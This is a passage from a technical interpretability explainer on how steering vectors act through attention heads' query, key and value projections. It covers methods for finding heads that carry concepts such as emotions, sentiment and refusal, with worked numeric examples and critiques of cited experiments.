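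The number of items also limits how low the p-value can go. Six emotions have only 720 orderings, so the minimum is about 0.0014, and four emotions have only 24, so the minimum is about 0.04.

Shuffling the emotions correctly still tests only the weak null hypothesis that the two sets of labels are unrelated. Any two models that separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions will pass, and so will a model and its own token embeddings, whose similarities matched those at layer 31 at 0.88 in Hollowell's experiment. A stricter test shuffles emotions only within the pleasant and unpleasant groups. Every shuffle then preserves the split between the groups, so a small p-value means that the models also match on finer distinctions, such as whether "afraid" is closer to "nervous" than to "angry".

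Noise in the vectors limits how similar they can appear in any of these comparisons. Suppose someone computes the "afraid" vector twice from separate samples of stories, and the two versions have a cosine of 0.8. Another extraction method that finds exactly the same concept from a sample of similar quality will then also reach only about 0.8. A cosine of 0.75 between the two methods therefore means they agree almost as well as the noise allows, though without the 0.8 for comparison it would look like partial disagreement.

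## What a query, key and value projection does to a direction

Adding the "afraid" direction to the residual stream can change which tokens an attention head attends to, what it copies from them, or both, because the head's query, key and value matrices each transform the direction differently.

### The four parts of a steered score

Suppose we add cu to the residual vector at every position just before a head, where u is a direction of length 1 and c is the dose. Leaving layer normalisation and position information aside for now, the head then does the following:

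1. Every query changes by the same vector: q_i becomes q_i + cW_Q u.
2. Every key also changes by the same vector: k_j becomes k_j + cW_K u.
3. To score source token j for token i, the head takes the dot product of the new query and the new key. Multiplied out, this is q_i·k_j + c(W_Q u)·k_j + cq_i·(W_K u) + c²(W_Q u)·(W_K u), all divided by √d_k.

| Part of the score | Differs between source tokens j? | Effect on attention |
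|---|---|---|
| Original score, q_i·k_j | Yes | The pattern without steering |
| Query term, c(W_Q u)·k_j | Yes | Moves attention towards tokens whose keys match W_Q u |
| Key term, cq_i·(W_K u) | No | None |
| Squared term, c²(W_Q u)·(W_K u) | No | None |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same number s to every score multiplies each numerator and the sum by e^s, which cancels. Only the query term can therefore change the attention weights.

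Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove this and express the result as a ratio. For two source tokens j and m,

new a_ij / new a_im = (a_ij / a_im) × exp(c(W_Q u)·(k_j − k_m) / √d_k)

Adding u to a head's query input, at any dose, changes the attention pattern only if the tokens' keys have different dot products with W_Q u.

Suppose token i attends to tokens A and B, with scores of 1 and 0 after the division by √d_k, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the query term adds 0 to A and 2 to B, the scores become 1 and 2 and the weights swap to 0.27 and 0.73. If the key term instead adds 5 to both, the scores become 6 and 5 and the weights stay at 0.73 and 0.27.

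### The value path

The values change by the same vector too, so v_j becomes v_j + cW_V u. Because the attention weights sum to 1, averaging these copies of cW_V u gives back cW_V u. The steered output is therefore

output_i = W_O Σ_j (new a_ij) v_j + cW_O W_V u

The added part, cW_O W_V u, doesn't depend on the text or on where the head attends. Suppose the values in the example are single numbers, 10 for A and 20 for B, and the constant cW_V u is 3. Before W_O is applied, the head's output rises from 12.7 to 20.3. Of this increase, 4.6 comes from the shift in attention and 3 from the constant. If A and B had the same value, the shift in attention would have no effect.

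Steering through the query can only change how the head mixes information already in the context, while steering through the value adds the same vector whatever the context contains.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, call the projected vector a steering value vector and interpret it with the logit lens. One vector they trained to make Gemma 2 2B refuse requests promoted meaningless tokens such as "httphttps" when they projected it directly onto the vocabulary. After passing through one head's value and output matrices, the same vector promoted "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head gave meaningful tokens only after they reversed the sign of its output, which suggests that it opposed the effect of the others. They picked the displayed tokens from the top 20 for each head, so these examples look cleaner than the full lists. Still, a concept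 direction that gives meaningless tokens under the logit lens can give meaningful ones after a head transforms it.

W_K u can still matter in ordinary text, where the concept is stronger at some tokens than at others. If token j has strength s_j along u, its key contains s_j W_K u, and this term's contribution to the score differs between tokens. A head could use this difference to find the frightened character in a story. Adding "afraid" equally to every token can't reveal such a head, because the change to the keys cancels.

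### Where the cancellation fails

**Layer normalisation.** Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, divide each residual vector by its root mean square before the head reads it, then multiply each dimension by a learned scale. Cheng and colleagues redo the derivation with this step included. The model divides each token's copy of cu by that token's root mean square, so the key term is larger for tokens with shorter residual vectors. If the vector at B is 25% longer than the one at A, a key term of 5 at A is 4 at B. The gap between the scores in the example grows from 1 to 2, and the attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The value path still adds a vector in a fixed direction, but its length varies between tokens.

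Normalisation also shrinks the original scores. Adding a vector half as long as the activation, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in their preference experiment, makes the activation about 12% longer if the two are perpendicular. Dividing by this greater length shrinks the original part of each query and key by about 11%, which shrinks their dot product by 20%. Scores of 1 and 0 become 0.8 and 0, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.31. Any perpendicular vector of the same length causes this part of the change, whatever concept it represents.

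Researchers can avoid both problems by adding the vector after normalisation, at the input of the attention block. Torop and colleagues' proof assumes this.

**Rotary position embeddings.** Llama, Gemma and many other models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation acts on pairs of head-space dimensions. A vector that enters before the rotation points in a different direction in every key, so the key term depends on the distance between the two tokens. For example, if a pair of dimensions turns by 60 degrees per token and the key term is 5 at distance 0, it is 2.5 at distance 1 and −2.5 at distance 2. The squared term varies with distance in the same way.

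In Llama 2, the fastest pair of dimensions turns by about 57 degrees per token, but half the pairs turn by less than 0.6 degrees. How well the key term cancels therefore depends on which dimensions W_K u lies in and how far apart the tokens are. Values don't rotate, so the value path is unaffected.

Torop and colleagues leave the rotation out of their derivation and write that including it takes only minor modifications. That is right if the vector is added after the rotation. If it is added before the rotation, to the residual stream or the attention input, the key term generally doesn't cancel.

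If we steer only B, the key term is added to B's score but not to A's. A key term of 5 then gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 5, so B gets 98% of the attention. If we also steer the token that is attending, the squared term changes B's score too. This term contains c², so it has the same sign for positive and negative doses, and steering towards and away from a concept needn't have opposite effects. In their preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the tokens of some activities, so part of the effect may have come from later tokens attending more, or less, to those activities.

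The added vector is the same at every token only in the layer where it enters. After that, attention and MLP blocks respond to it differently at different tokens. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured this with vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. At each later layer, they computed the cosine similarity between each token's change in activation and the average change. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was at least 0.8 one layer later, fell gradually but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the final layers. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length of a token's change lies outside the direction of the average change, and that part can redirect attention through the keys.

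### How strongly a head reads a direction

The length of W_Q u shows how much of a direction survives the query projection, but it needs a reference value because some heads have larger matrices than others. For a random direction of length 1, each squared coordinate averages 1/d and the product of two different coordinates averages zero. The average of |W_Q u|² is therefore ‖W_Q‖²_F / d, where ‖W_Q‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Dividing by the square root of this average gives the projection gain:

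gain = |W_Q u| / √(‖W_Q‖²_F / d)

A gain of 1 means the head reads u about as strongly as a random direction. Take a toy matrix W_Q with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared entries sum to 5 and d is 3, so a random direction has a typical projected length of √(5/3), or 1.29. The direction (1, 0, 0) has length 2 after projection, so its gain is 2/1.29, or 1.55. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a gain of 0, so adding any multiple of it to the head's input doesn't change the head's queries.

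The same formula works for keys and values. For values, W_O W_V is usually the better matrix, since it gives the length of what the head writes back to the residual stream. The calculation should also include any learned normalisation scales, because they can enlarge some dimensions much more than others.

In Llama 2 7B, the direction that a head reads most strongly always has a gain of at least √(d/d_k) = √(4,096/128), or 5.7. Random directions have gains much closer to 1, with a standard deviation of about 6% if the head reads 128 directions equally strongly and about 16% if it reads mainly 20. A gain of 1.2 is therefore around three standard deviations above average in the first case but little more than one in the second.

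A direction u can have a high query gain and still leave attention unchanged, because W_Q u may be perpendicular to all the differences between keys. A better measure of rerouting is how much c(W_Q u)·k_j / √d_k varies between the tokens of real texts. A difference of 0.1 between two tokens changes the ratio of their attention weights by about 10%, and a difference of 2 changes it by a factor of 7.4.

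### Angles change under projection

Projection into head space discards most of the residual stream's dimensions, so it can change the angle between two directions by any amount. Suppose W_Q has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It maps the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to the same vector, (1, 0), so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 1. Projection can also make similar directions perpendicular. The vectors (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but a projection that keeps only the first two coordinates maps them to (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are perpendicular.

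Two concept directions u and w that look independent in the residual stream may have the same effect on a head's queries. To find out whether the head distinguishes them, researchers have to compare W_Q u and W_Q w. They also need to allow for a wider range of similarities by chance, because head space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

Attention between two tokens depends on (W_Q u)·(W_K w), which involves two different matrices and can be large even if u and w are perpendicular in the residual stream.

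*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism of this kind in Llama 3 70B. The model read stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one of them believes. At the token for each drink, the model stores an address, which marks whether the drink appeared first or second. At the end of the question, it builds a pointer, which refers to the drink it needs. The pointer and the address have a high dot product after the query and key projections, though they needn't be copies of each other.

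The researchers tested the pointer by replacing the last token's residual vector with the one from a second story, with the order reversed and different drinks. At layers 34 to 52, the model answered with the other drink from the original story. That drink was wrong for both stories, so the replacement must have moved a reference rather than the drink itself. From layer 56 on, the same replacement transferred the second story's drink. The cosine between a pointer and an address in the residual stream might not have shown this connection.

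The result also applies to the two nearly perpendicular sets of emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found, one for the person speaking and one for the other person. An attention head could still match the two sets, and you can only tell by examining its query and key matrices.

Because projection is linear, the difference in means of the queries equals W_Q times the difference in means of the attention inputs, as long as both use the same texts and tokens. Projecting the top principal component or logistic-regression weights doesn't give the same direction as computing them from the queries, because both depend on how activations vary in the space where they are computed.

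### Which path matters in practice

The algebra shows how a direction can act on a head, but not how much each path contributes to a behavioural effect. Cheng and colleagues measured these contributions for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, added it at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones.

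They then steered again with one component held fixed in its unsteered state. Freezing all attention weights changed the success rates by 8.83% on average, while freezing the values changed them by 64%. Removing only the direct copy of the vector from the inputs to the value projections changed them by 47%, and removing it from the inputs to the MLPs changed them by 45%. For refusal, then, steering works largely through the value path, and changes in attention contribute little. They added the vector at a single layer in each model, and other concepts may work differently.

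Sinii and colleagues got a similar result for reasoning. They added the vector they had trained for the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to one query, key or value projection of the final block at a time. Only the value projection of one head made a difference, and together with the MLP it accounted for the vector's full gain in accuracy. According to the algebra, adding the vector to the keys should do little, but adding it to the queries could have mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single projection or head accounted for the rest of the gain, so several heads may contribute together.

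### Steering queries and values separately

Without rotary embeddings, adding a vector to the attention input is the same as steering the queries and values of every head in that layer with the same strength, because the change to the keys cancels. Torop and colleagues asked whether separate strengths would work better. Their method, DISCO, computes one difference-in-means vector in each head's query space and another in its value space, then adds them at every token.

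They tested DISCO on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with four behaviours: truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, which here means being willing to accept changes to one's goals, even for the worse. GPT-4o scored the last three from 1 to 4, and for these they allowed only doses at which at most 3% of the validation answers were incoherent. They compared DISCO with seven other places to add a vector. The table gives some of the results for promoting each behaviour.

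| Where the vector enters | Corrigibility, Llama | Corrigibility, Gemma | Truthfulness in multiple choice, Llama | Truthful and informative answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.94 | 1.56 | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Layer output | 2.78 | 2.45 | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Attention input | 2.99 | 3.03 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Queries | 3.29 | 2.66 | 84.4% | 65.8% |
| Values | 2.93 | 3.17 | 79.0% | 83.1% |
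| Queries and values | 3.49 | 3.61 | 84.4% | 80.7% |

Some version of DISCO had the best score in 13 of 16 comparisons. Query steering did better than value steering on multiple choice and worse on open questions. Torop and colleagues suggest that this is because the correct answer appears in a multiple-choice prompt but not in an open question, so attending to different tokens can be enough for multiple choice.

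Across both models and all behaviours, the highest tolerable dose for queries was 3 to 8 times that for values. The limit for the attention input was close to that for values. So when a vector enters both queries and values, the values limit the dose, and the queries get much less than their own limit. This may be part of why Cheng and colleagues saw so little effect from redirected attention, though they studied other models and another behaviour.

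Some of DISCO's advantage probably comes from extra tuning, since the combined version has two steering strengths to tune and most of the alternatives have one. All seven alternatives also use difference-in-means vectors, so the comparison is evidence about where to steer, but it doesn't show that the effects are specific to the chosen directions.

### Keeping attention on the important tokens

Query steering works by moving attention, so it can move attention away from tokens that the model needs for other tasks. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each head, they defined the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. With query steering at a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage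 points of attention in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generated token.

Query steering works only by changing attention, so a steering vector made perpendicular to all differences between keys has no effect. Even removing from the vector just the directions that account for 20% of the variation in keys largely eliminated the steering effect.

Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), removes only the part that moves attention between the focus and the tail:

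1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples, such as maths problems and reading comprehension, and record the keys.
2. For each head, take the differences Δk between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens, and average the matrices Δk Δkᵀ to get a matrix M.
3. Find the top eigenvectors of M, as many as it takes to account for 90% of its total, and project the head's steering vector off them.
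4. Do this only for the 20% of heads with the highest rᵀMr / |r|², where r is the head's query steering vector. This ratio measures how strongly a vector of a given length changes the score gaps between focus and tail. The other heads keep their original vectors.

Suppose two focus tokens have keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), a tail token has key (0, 0), and the query is (1, 0). Ignoring √d_k, the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the focus tokens get 94% of the attention. Adding the steering vector (−1, 1) to the query changes the scores to 1, −1 and 0, and the focus share falls to 76%. The differences between the focus keys and the tail key are (2, 1) and (2, −1), so the top eigenvector of M is (1, 0). Projecting it out of the steering vector leaves (0, 1). Adding that to the original query gives scores of 3, 1 and 0 and a focus share of 96%, but it still shifts attention from the second focus token to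 the first.

On Llama, SKOP kept nearly all of the effect of ordinary query steering. The corrigibility score was 3.19 with SKOP and 3.22 with query steering, and the truthfulness scores were 65.9% and 66.1%. Average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks was 59.6% without steering, 26.6% with query steering and 55.5% with SKOP. Steering the attention input had stronger effects than SKOP on three of the four behaviours, but lowered average accuracy to 17%. These losses are large partly because Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise the behaviour, without the limit on incoherent answers that Torop and colleagues used. SKOP preserved accuracy at every strength they tested.

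The improvement could simply come from projection shortening the vectors, or leaving the risky heads alone could be enough to produce it. Experiments on Llama at a fixed strength tested both explanations.

| Intervention | Truthful and informative answers | Accuracy on two unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 72.9% |
| Original vectors, all heads | 65.6% | 29.3% |
| Original vectors, only the 20% riskiest heads | 54.5% | 43.8% |
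| Original vectors, only the other 80% | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| All heads, with vectors on the riskiest heads shortened to SKOP's lengths | 64.5% | 36.4% |
| SKOP | 64.1% | 62.6% |

Shortening the vectors preserved the steering effect but recovered little of the lost accuracy, so the direction that SKOP removes matters. A stricter control would remove the same number of random directions from each vector to test whether the choice of eigenvectors matters too.

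The original vectors raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 29.1. Steering the riskiest heads with only the part of the vectors that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0. Steering them with only the part SKOP removes raised truthfulness by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4.

The failures that SKOP prevents look like attention failures. Under power-seeking steering, the model sometimes claimed that a maths problem lacked information that was in the prompt. For example, one prompt included the 15-dollar cost of a pizza delivery, but the model answered that the cost was not provided. On 100 problems, this happened in 11% of answers with ordinary query steering and 1% with SKOP. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with ordinary query steering and 70% with SKOP. With only 100 problems, the gap between 70% and 75% could easily be due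 to chance.

Longer texts make the problem worse, probably because they contain more unimportant tokens whose keys happen to match the added query vector. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering, 55.7% with attention-input steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

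The examples that SKOP uses to find the focus tokens include problems from GSM8K, a set of maths problems that is also one of the four benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. With only reading-comprehension texts, average accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 55.5% for the mixed set and 26.6% for ordinary query steering. SKOP also applies only to steering in query space. A vector in the residual stream changes the values and the MLP inputs too, and projecting it off key differences would not prevent the damage from those changes.

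## Finding which attention heads use a direction

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Llama 2 7B has 1,024, and most of them probably do little with any one concept direction. To find the heads that use a direction, researchers can first score every head from its weight matrices, then intervene on the highest-scoring heads while the model processes real text. Scoring comes first because it takes only a few matrix multiplications per head and because it uses no text, so the ranking can't overfit to the test prompts.

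### Scoring the heads from their weights

For a concept direction u, the scoring has three steps.

1. For each head, compute how strongly the query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the combined value and output matrices W_O W_V transmit u, using the projection gain from the previous section.
2. Project W_O W_V u onto the output vocabulary with the logit lens, to see which tokens the head would promote when it copies u from one token to another.
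3. Rank the heads by each gain and compare the top values with baselines.

The key gain needs a correction because W_K may transmit u strongly into a part of head space that W_Q never uses, where no query can match it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) therefore uses the product W_QᵀW_K, which counts a direction only to the extent that queries can respond to it. The corresponding product for the query side is W_KᵀW_Q.

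A high gain shows only that a head could use the direction. Let s_j = x_j·u be the reading at token j. Ignoring normalization, the part of the head's output at token i that comes from u is

(Σ_j a_ij s_j) W_O W_V u

The gain, which measures W_O W_V u, depends only on the weights and the direction, but the sum also depends on the text. Suppose head A has a gain of 4 and attends to tokens with an average reading of 0.1, while head B has a gain of 1.2 and attends to tokens with an average reading of 2. If their matrices are otherwise of similar size, head B writes six times as much of the concept (2.4 against 0.4), even though head A's gain is more than three times as high. A head with a high gain may also sit in an early layer, before the model has computed the concept, so its input almost never contains the direction.

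Wang's paper scores every possible connection between the components of seven models and describes the result as "potential connectivity, not traffic". Researchers have to run a model to measure how much it uses each connection.

### Confirming the heads on real text

Patching copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. The two Tylenol messages from earlier, with 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, would work as the inputs for these runs.

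1. Choose an outcome, such as the logit of an alarmed first word minus the logit of a cheerful one. Suppose it is −1 for the 1,000 mg message and 3 for the 8,000 mg message.
2. Run the model on the 8,000 mg message and save the output of every head.
3. Run the model on the 1,000 mg message, but replace one head's output with the saved one. If the outcome rises from −1 to 0, this head transfers 1 of the 4 units that separate the messages, or 25%.
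4. Repeat this for each head on the shortlist and average over many pairs of messages.

Ablating a head tests whether the model depends on it. It's usually better to replace the head's output with its average over ordinary text than with zero. Later layers may rely on the constant part of the output, and zeroing the output removes that part too, which can damage the model for reasons unrelated to fear.

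Both interventions change everything the head carries, so they show that the head matters for the outcome but not that it uses u. A narrower test changes only the component along u in the head's input. If x is the activation from the 1,000 mg message and x′ the one from the 8,000 mg message, the head receives x − (x·u)u + (x′·u)u in place of x. Doing this separately for the query, key and value inputs shows which of them matters.

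Testing heads one at a time can miss a lot, because several heads may do the same job. Wang studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier copy, in GPT-2 small. The experiment measured how much better the model predicted a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appeared. Ablating the five known induction heads, by replacing their outputs with averages, removed 60.8% of this improvement. Wang had also grouped the model's heads into communities using only the weights, and one community of 30 contained all five. Ablating all 30 removed 94.7% of the improvement, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect when ablated alone.

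### Sentiment stored at commas

In an early study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a sentiment direction in the Pythia models, a family of open research models. They searched for the direction that changed the model's prediction the most when they swapped its component between positive and negative template reviews. They then replaced the component along this direction with its average, at every token and layer, while a model with 2.8 billion parameters classified real film-review sentences. Accuracy started at 100% because they had kept only sentences that the model classified correctly.

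| What they replaced with an average | Accuracy (50% is chance) |
|---|---|
| The component along a random direction, at all tokens | above 99% |
| The component along the sentiment direction, at all tokens | 62% |
| The component along the sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% |
| The entire activation, at commas only | 81% |

Commas have no sentiment of their own, yet ablating the direction at the commas caused 18 of the 38 points of damage. Replacing the whole activation there did little more damage than replacing only its component along the direction, so for this task the direction seems to contain nearly all the useful information at the commas.

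Tigges and colleagues used short stories to trace the information through attention. In one, for example, Jack loves or hates parties and the model has to complete "Jack feels very". They patched the value vectors of all heads at chosen tokens and froze the attention pattern so the heads couldn't respond by attending elsewhere. The difference between the positive and negative completions fell by 38% when they patched the phrases that state the preference, 37% when they patched the commas and periods, and 75% when they patched all values. Punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed the preference. Patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when there was no such text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

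Searching only for heads that attend to words like "trembling" can miss heads that use the fear direction. A head that attends to the period after a frightening sentence may carry more of the concept, even though its attention pattern would look uninteresting. Plotting the reading s_j at the tokens each head attends to would reveal such a head.

### How a refusal vector travels

The refusal experiments in the previous section showed that steering works mostly through the values and MLPs. Cheng and colleagues also traced the individual connections, treating the model as a graph in which an edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. In Gemma 2 2B, with the vector added at layer 15, the graph has 8,790 edges from that layer onwards.

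Patching each edge separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with gradients. For each edge, they multiplied the change steering causes in the earlier component's output by the gradient of the outcome with respect to the later component's input, averaged over ten steering strengths. The outcome was the logit of the steered model's next token minus that of the unsteered model's next token. They computed it at every position of the reply where the two models' next tokens differed.

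To check the estimates, they steered the model but set every edge outside a chosen subset to its unsteered value. In Gemma, the top 10% of edges preserved about 85% of the steering effect. Random subsets twice as large preserved less than 10%. The next table shows where edges arrive in Gemma, for all eligible edges and for the 100 highest-scoring ones.

| Destination | Share of all 8,790 edges | Share of the top 100 |
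|---|---|---|
| Queries | 46% | 0% |
| Keys | 23% | 0% |
| Values | 23% | 16% |
| MLPs | 7% | 50% |
| Unembedding | 1% | 34% |

The top edges rarely lead to queries or keys, as one would expect if steering hardly works through attention patterns. In Gemma, they also lead to values less often than randomly chosen edges do, and mostly go to the MLPs and the final unembedding. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, values are overrepresented among the top edges (32% against 19% in Llama, 24% against 16% in Qwen), but over half of the top edges still lead to MLPs. About a quarter of Gemma's top edges start at the added vector, and the rest pass on changes that heads and MLPs have already made.

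The part of a steering vector's effect that passes directly through a head's values is that head's steering value vector. Its direction is fixed and only its length varies with the text. The logit lens ranks tokens in the same order at any length, so each head has a single list of promoted tokens for a given steering vector.

These lists vary in quality. For the trained Gemma vector from the previous section, about three-quarters of the top 20 tokens from head 1 of layer 16 concern prohibition or safety. For head 7 of layer 17, the paper's figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full top 20 also includes "ciudad" (Spanish for "city"), "jButton" and many word fragments. Three vaguely relevant words out of 20 are weak evidence that a head transmits refusal.

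Head 6 of layer 17, whose tokens made sense only after a sign flip, works against the steering. Its score was strongly negative, meaning the change in its output pushes the prediction back towards the unsteered one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that superposition could be the cause, since a vector that expresses a concept well in some heads may have to express its opposite in others. Such a head can hide a real effect by cancelling it when researchers add up the contributions of several heads.

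The paper also compares difference in means with two kinds of trained vector. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important edges overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the edges found for one vector worked for the others. Head 1 of layer 16 promoted words for "forbidden" for all three. One explanation is that the vectors share a component that this head reads. But the head may also promote such words for many inputs, including vectors unrelated to refusal. Passing a few hundred random directions through the head would distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Similarly, the shared edges may be the route by which the model refuses, whatever triggers the refusal, or they may not be specific to refusal. Steering towards another concept at the same layer would test this.

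### Heads that write emotions

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a four-step procedure to look for the heads and neurons behind six emotions in Llama 3.2 3B. (This group is unrelated to the single author of the communication map.)

1. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words and had the model reply to each one six times, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt after every attention and MLP block.
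2. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions, which removes what the event itself contributes. Averaging the remainders over events gave one direction per emotion and block.
3. They set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the reading along the emotion's direction fell right after that attention block.
4. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the dot product of the emotion direction and the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. This product is exactly what the neuron contributes to the reading.

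They then tested the highest-ranked heads and neurons on 480 new events. Setting the top two to four neurons per layer to zero sharply reduced the emotion reading, and extending this to 128 neurons had little further effect. Removing the top few heads per layer had a similar effect. In the reverse test, they dropped the instruction to express an emotion and added the average change that the emotion normally causes in the selected heads or neurons. The reading rose, and the first few heads or neurons again caused most of the change. The same interventions on random heads or neurons, averaged over ten draws, had almost no effect.

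This control is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on the same reading they later used as the outcome. Suppose four heads contribute 5, 1, −1 and −2 to the reading along some random direction. Removing the top head lowers the reading by 5, from 3 to −2, while removing a random head lowers it by 0.75 on average. The selected head has a much larger effect even though the direction is meaningless. Testing on new events protects against choosing heads that only worked on the original texts, but it doesn't solve this problem. A stronger baseline would repeat the whole procedure, including the selection of heads, for random or label-shuffled directions.

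Their test on generated text doesn't have this problem. They assembled a circuit of heads and neurons for each emotion and activated it without any emotional instruction. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% for steering with the direction. GPT-4o-mini was told which emotion to look for, which may have inflated the scores. Because the directions come from prompts that name the emotion, some of the selected heads may transmit the instruction to sound angry rather than a more general representation of anger.

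The circuits also give evidence on whether heads are specific to one emotion. On average, two emotions' circuits overlapped by 0.454 in heads and 0.056 in neurons. Some overlap would occur by chance. The circuits contain ten components per block on average, and each layer of this model has 24 heads and 8,192 neurons. Two random sets of ten heads would overlap by about 0.42 as a share of one set, or about 0.26 as a share of all heads in either set. For neurons, chance gives about 0.001 or less. Wang and colleagues conclude that emotions have separate neurons but share attention pathways, but the heads may overlap little more than random selections would, while the neurons overlap far more. The chance figures are rough because the circuits don't take the same number of components from every block.

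The directions didn't all transfer equally well to another model. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering produced happiness and surprise in over 92% of replies but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in fewer than 5%, even though asking for the emotions in the prompt worked in 84–96% of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. Whatever the cause, finding heads for "afraid" in one model is not evidence that another model has similar heads.

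### When an emotion returns with a person

Sofroniew and colleagues found indirect evidence that attention heads retrieve emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 16 scenarios, they tracked emotion readings as a text moved from one person to another. When the text mentioned a person again, the reading for that person's emotion came back.

A name or a pronoun doesn't contain the emotion, so the model must get it from earlier tokens, and only attention moves information between tokens. At least one head must therefore be involved, but the readings don't show which heads or what they retrieve. A head could copy an emotion the model stored at the earlier mention of the person, much as the sentiment model stored its information at commas. It could also retrieve what happened to the person, and later layers could work out the emotion again.

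Patching could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could write two versions of a scenario in which the same person is frightened or calm, freeze the attention pattern, and swap the value vectors at the person's earlier mention. If the reading at the later mention changes, those value vectors carried the information. Swapping one head at a time would find the heads that carry it, and swapping only the component along "afraid" would test whether they carry it along that direction.

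### Baselines for claims about heads

A gain of 1.5 or a list of plausible tokens means little unless it is compared with what the same head does with other directions. The baselines below differ in which properties of the head and the direction they preserve.

| Baseline | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions through the same matrices | The head | Does the head transmit "afraid" more strongly than an arbitrary direction? |
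| Directions with the covariance of real activations | The head and the directions along which activations usually vary | Does it transmit "afraid" more strongly than ordinary variation in the text? |
| Random rotation of the residual stream before the head | How strongly the head amplifies its inputs, and the angles between concept directions | Does the head align with a whole set of directions more than chance allows? |
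| Random rotation of the queries relative to the keys | Both gains | Do the queries for one concept match the keys for another? |

For a single direction, randomly rotating the residual stream is equivalent to drawing a random direction, because the rotation sends u to every direction with equal probability. Rotation becomes useful with several directions because it preserves the similarities between them. If a head separates "afraid" from "sad" better than it does after random rotations, its weights favour that distinction, and the similarity between the two vectors can't explain the result.

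Rotating the queries relative to the keys preserves the lengths of W_Q u and W_K w and randomizes only their dot product, so it tests whether the two concepts align in the head's query-key space. Rotating the head's output randomizes which tokens it promotes. This baseline is easy for the refusal heads to beat, since trained heads usually promote some recognizable group of words. Feeding random directions to the unrotated head is a stricter baseline because it preserves the head's bias toward certain tokens.

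Covariance matters because heads tend to read directions along which activations vary a lot. For the matrix from the previous section with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a random direction has a typical projected length of 1.29. If the activations have variances of 9, 1 and 1 along the three axes, the typical length for directions that follow their covariance is about √(37/11), or 1.83. A direction with a gain of 1.4 would therefore look unusual compared with random directions but is typical of the activations. Subtracting the activations of two randomly chosen texts is a simple way to get directions with the right covariance.

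Wang's communication map shows how far trained weights are from the random-rotation baseline. It measures the alignment of a component that writes to the residual stream with one that reads from it by the coupling coefficient,

C = ‖RW‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W‖_F)

where W is the matrix that writes, R is the matrix that reads, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Under random rotation of either side, C² averages exactly 1/d, whatever the matrices. If the writer is a single concept direction, C² is the squared projection gain divided by d.

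A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so C for two neurons is the absolute cosine similarity between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 such neuron pairs. The exact distribution of the cosine between random directions in the model's 768 dimensions is known, so Wang could compare the observed counts with those expected by chance.

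| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

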